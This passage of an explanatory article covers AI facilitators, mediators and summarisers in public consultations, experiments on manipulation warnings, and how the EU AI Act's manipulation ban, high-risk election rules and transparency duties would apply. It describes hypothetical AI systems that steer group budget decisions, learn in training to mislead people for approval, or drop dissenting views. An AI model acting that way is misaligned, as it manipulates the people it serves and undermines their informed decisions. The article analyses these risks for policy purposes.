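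Across all the groups, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message, even when they resisted the manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be separate outcomes, so an organiser should not judge whether a warning worked by asking people if they noticed anything.

Neither experiment involved a group or a political decision. The warnings also relied on software detecting tactics in individual messages. They might help a resident talking privately to an AI advocate, but they would probably miss a facilitator that influences a budget by politely repeating figures. Whoever runs the warning software would also gain some influence over the debate, since they could set it to flag one side's claims more readily than the other's.

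### What European law covers

Weinberg notes that no international standard or certification exists for AI tools in deliberation, although election technology has international monitoring norms. He wants summarisers ruled out for public use unless independent tests show that they protect dissenting and rare views about as well as people do. For now, the most relevant general law is the European Union's AI Act, which regulates some kinds of AI influence but was not written with consultations in mind.

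Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The distortion can be either the objective or the effect of the technique, so a company cannot escape the ban just by showing that it never aimed to distort anyone's decision.

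The word "purposefully" still makes the ban hard to apply to accidental steering. In its 2025 guidelines, which do not bind the courts, the European Commission accepts that a system can manipulate without any person intending it, for example because it learned to in training. On that reading, the ban could cover a mediator that had learned to win approval by misleading people, but is much less likely to cover one that merely repeats the figures participants mention.

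The women's refuge would also face other obstacles if its town were in the European Union. A statistical study can show that groups with the facilitator give less on average, but not that this group would have decided differently without it. The £5,500 also went to other local causes, so a court might not regard the loss as significant harm. The case would be stronger if the council had secretly instructed the facilitator to mislead residents about the refuge, though the refuge would still have to show the harm.

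The Act also has a high-risk category for systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. Their developers will have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027. An AI advocate built to win votes in a referendum would clearly fall into this category. A mediator in a citizens' assembly normally would not, because the assembly only makes recommendations. Unlike Article 5, this category depends on intended use and does not mention effects, so even a summariser used in a referendum would probably fall outside it if its purpose were to inform voters, however much it swayed them in practice.

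Article 50 covers transparency, and most of it has applied since 2 August 2026. Developers must ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that an AI system produced it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. These rules also apply to a mediator that steers by accident, but they only require disclosure that AI is involved, not which side it favours. A council whose staff reviewed an AI summary and took responsibility for it could publish it without an AI label, even if they had not noticed that the repair was missing.
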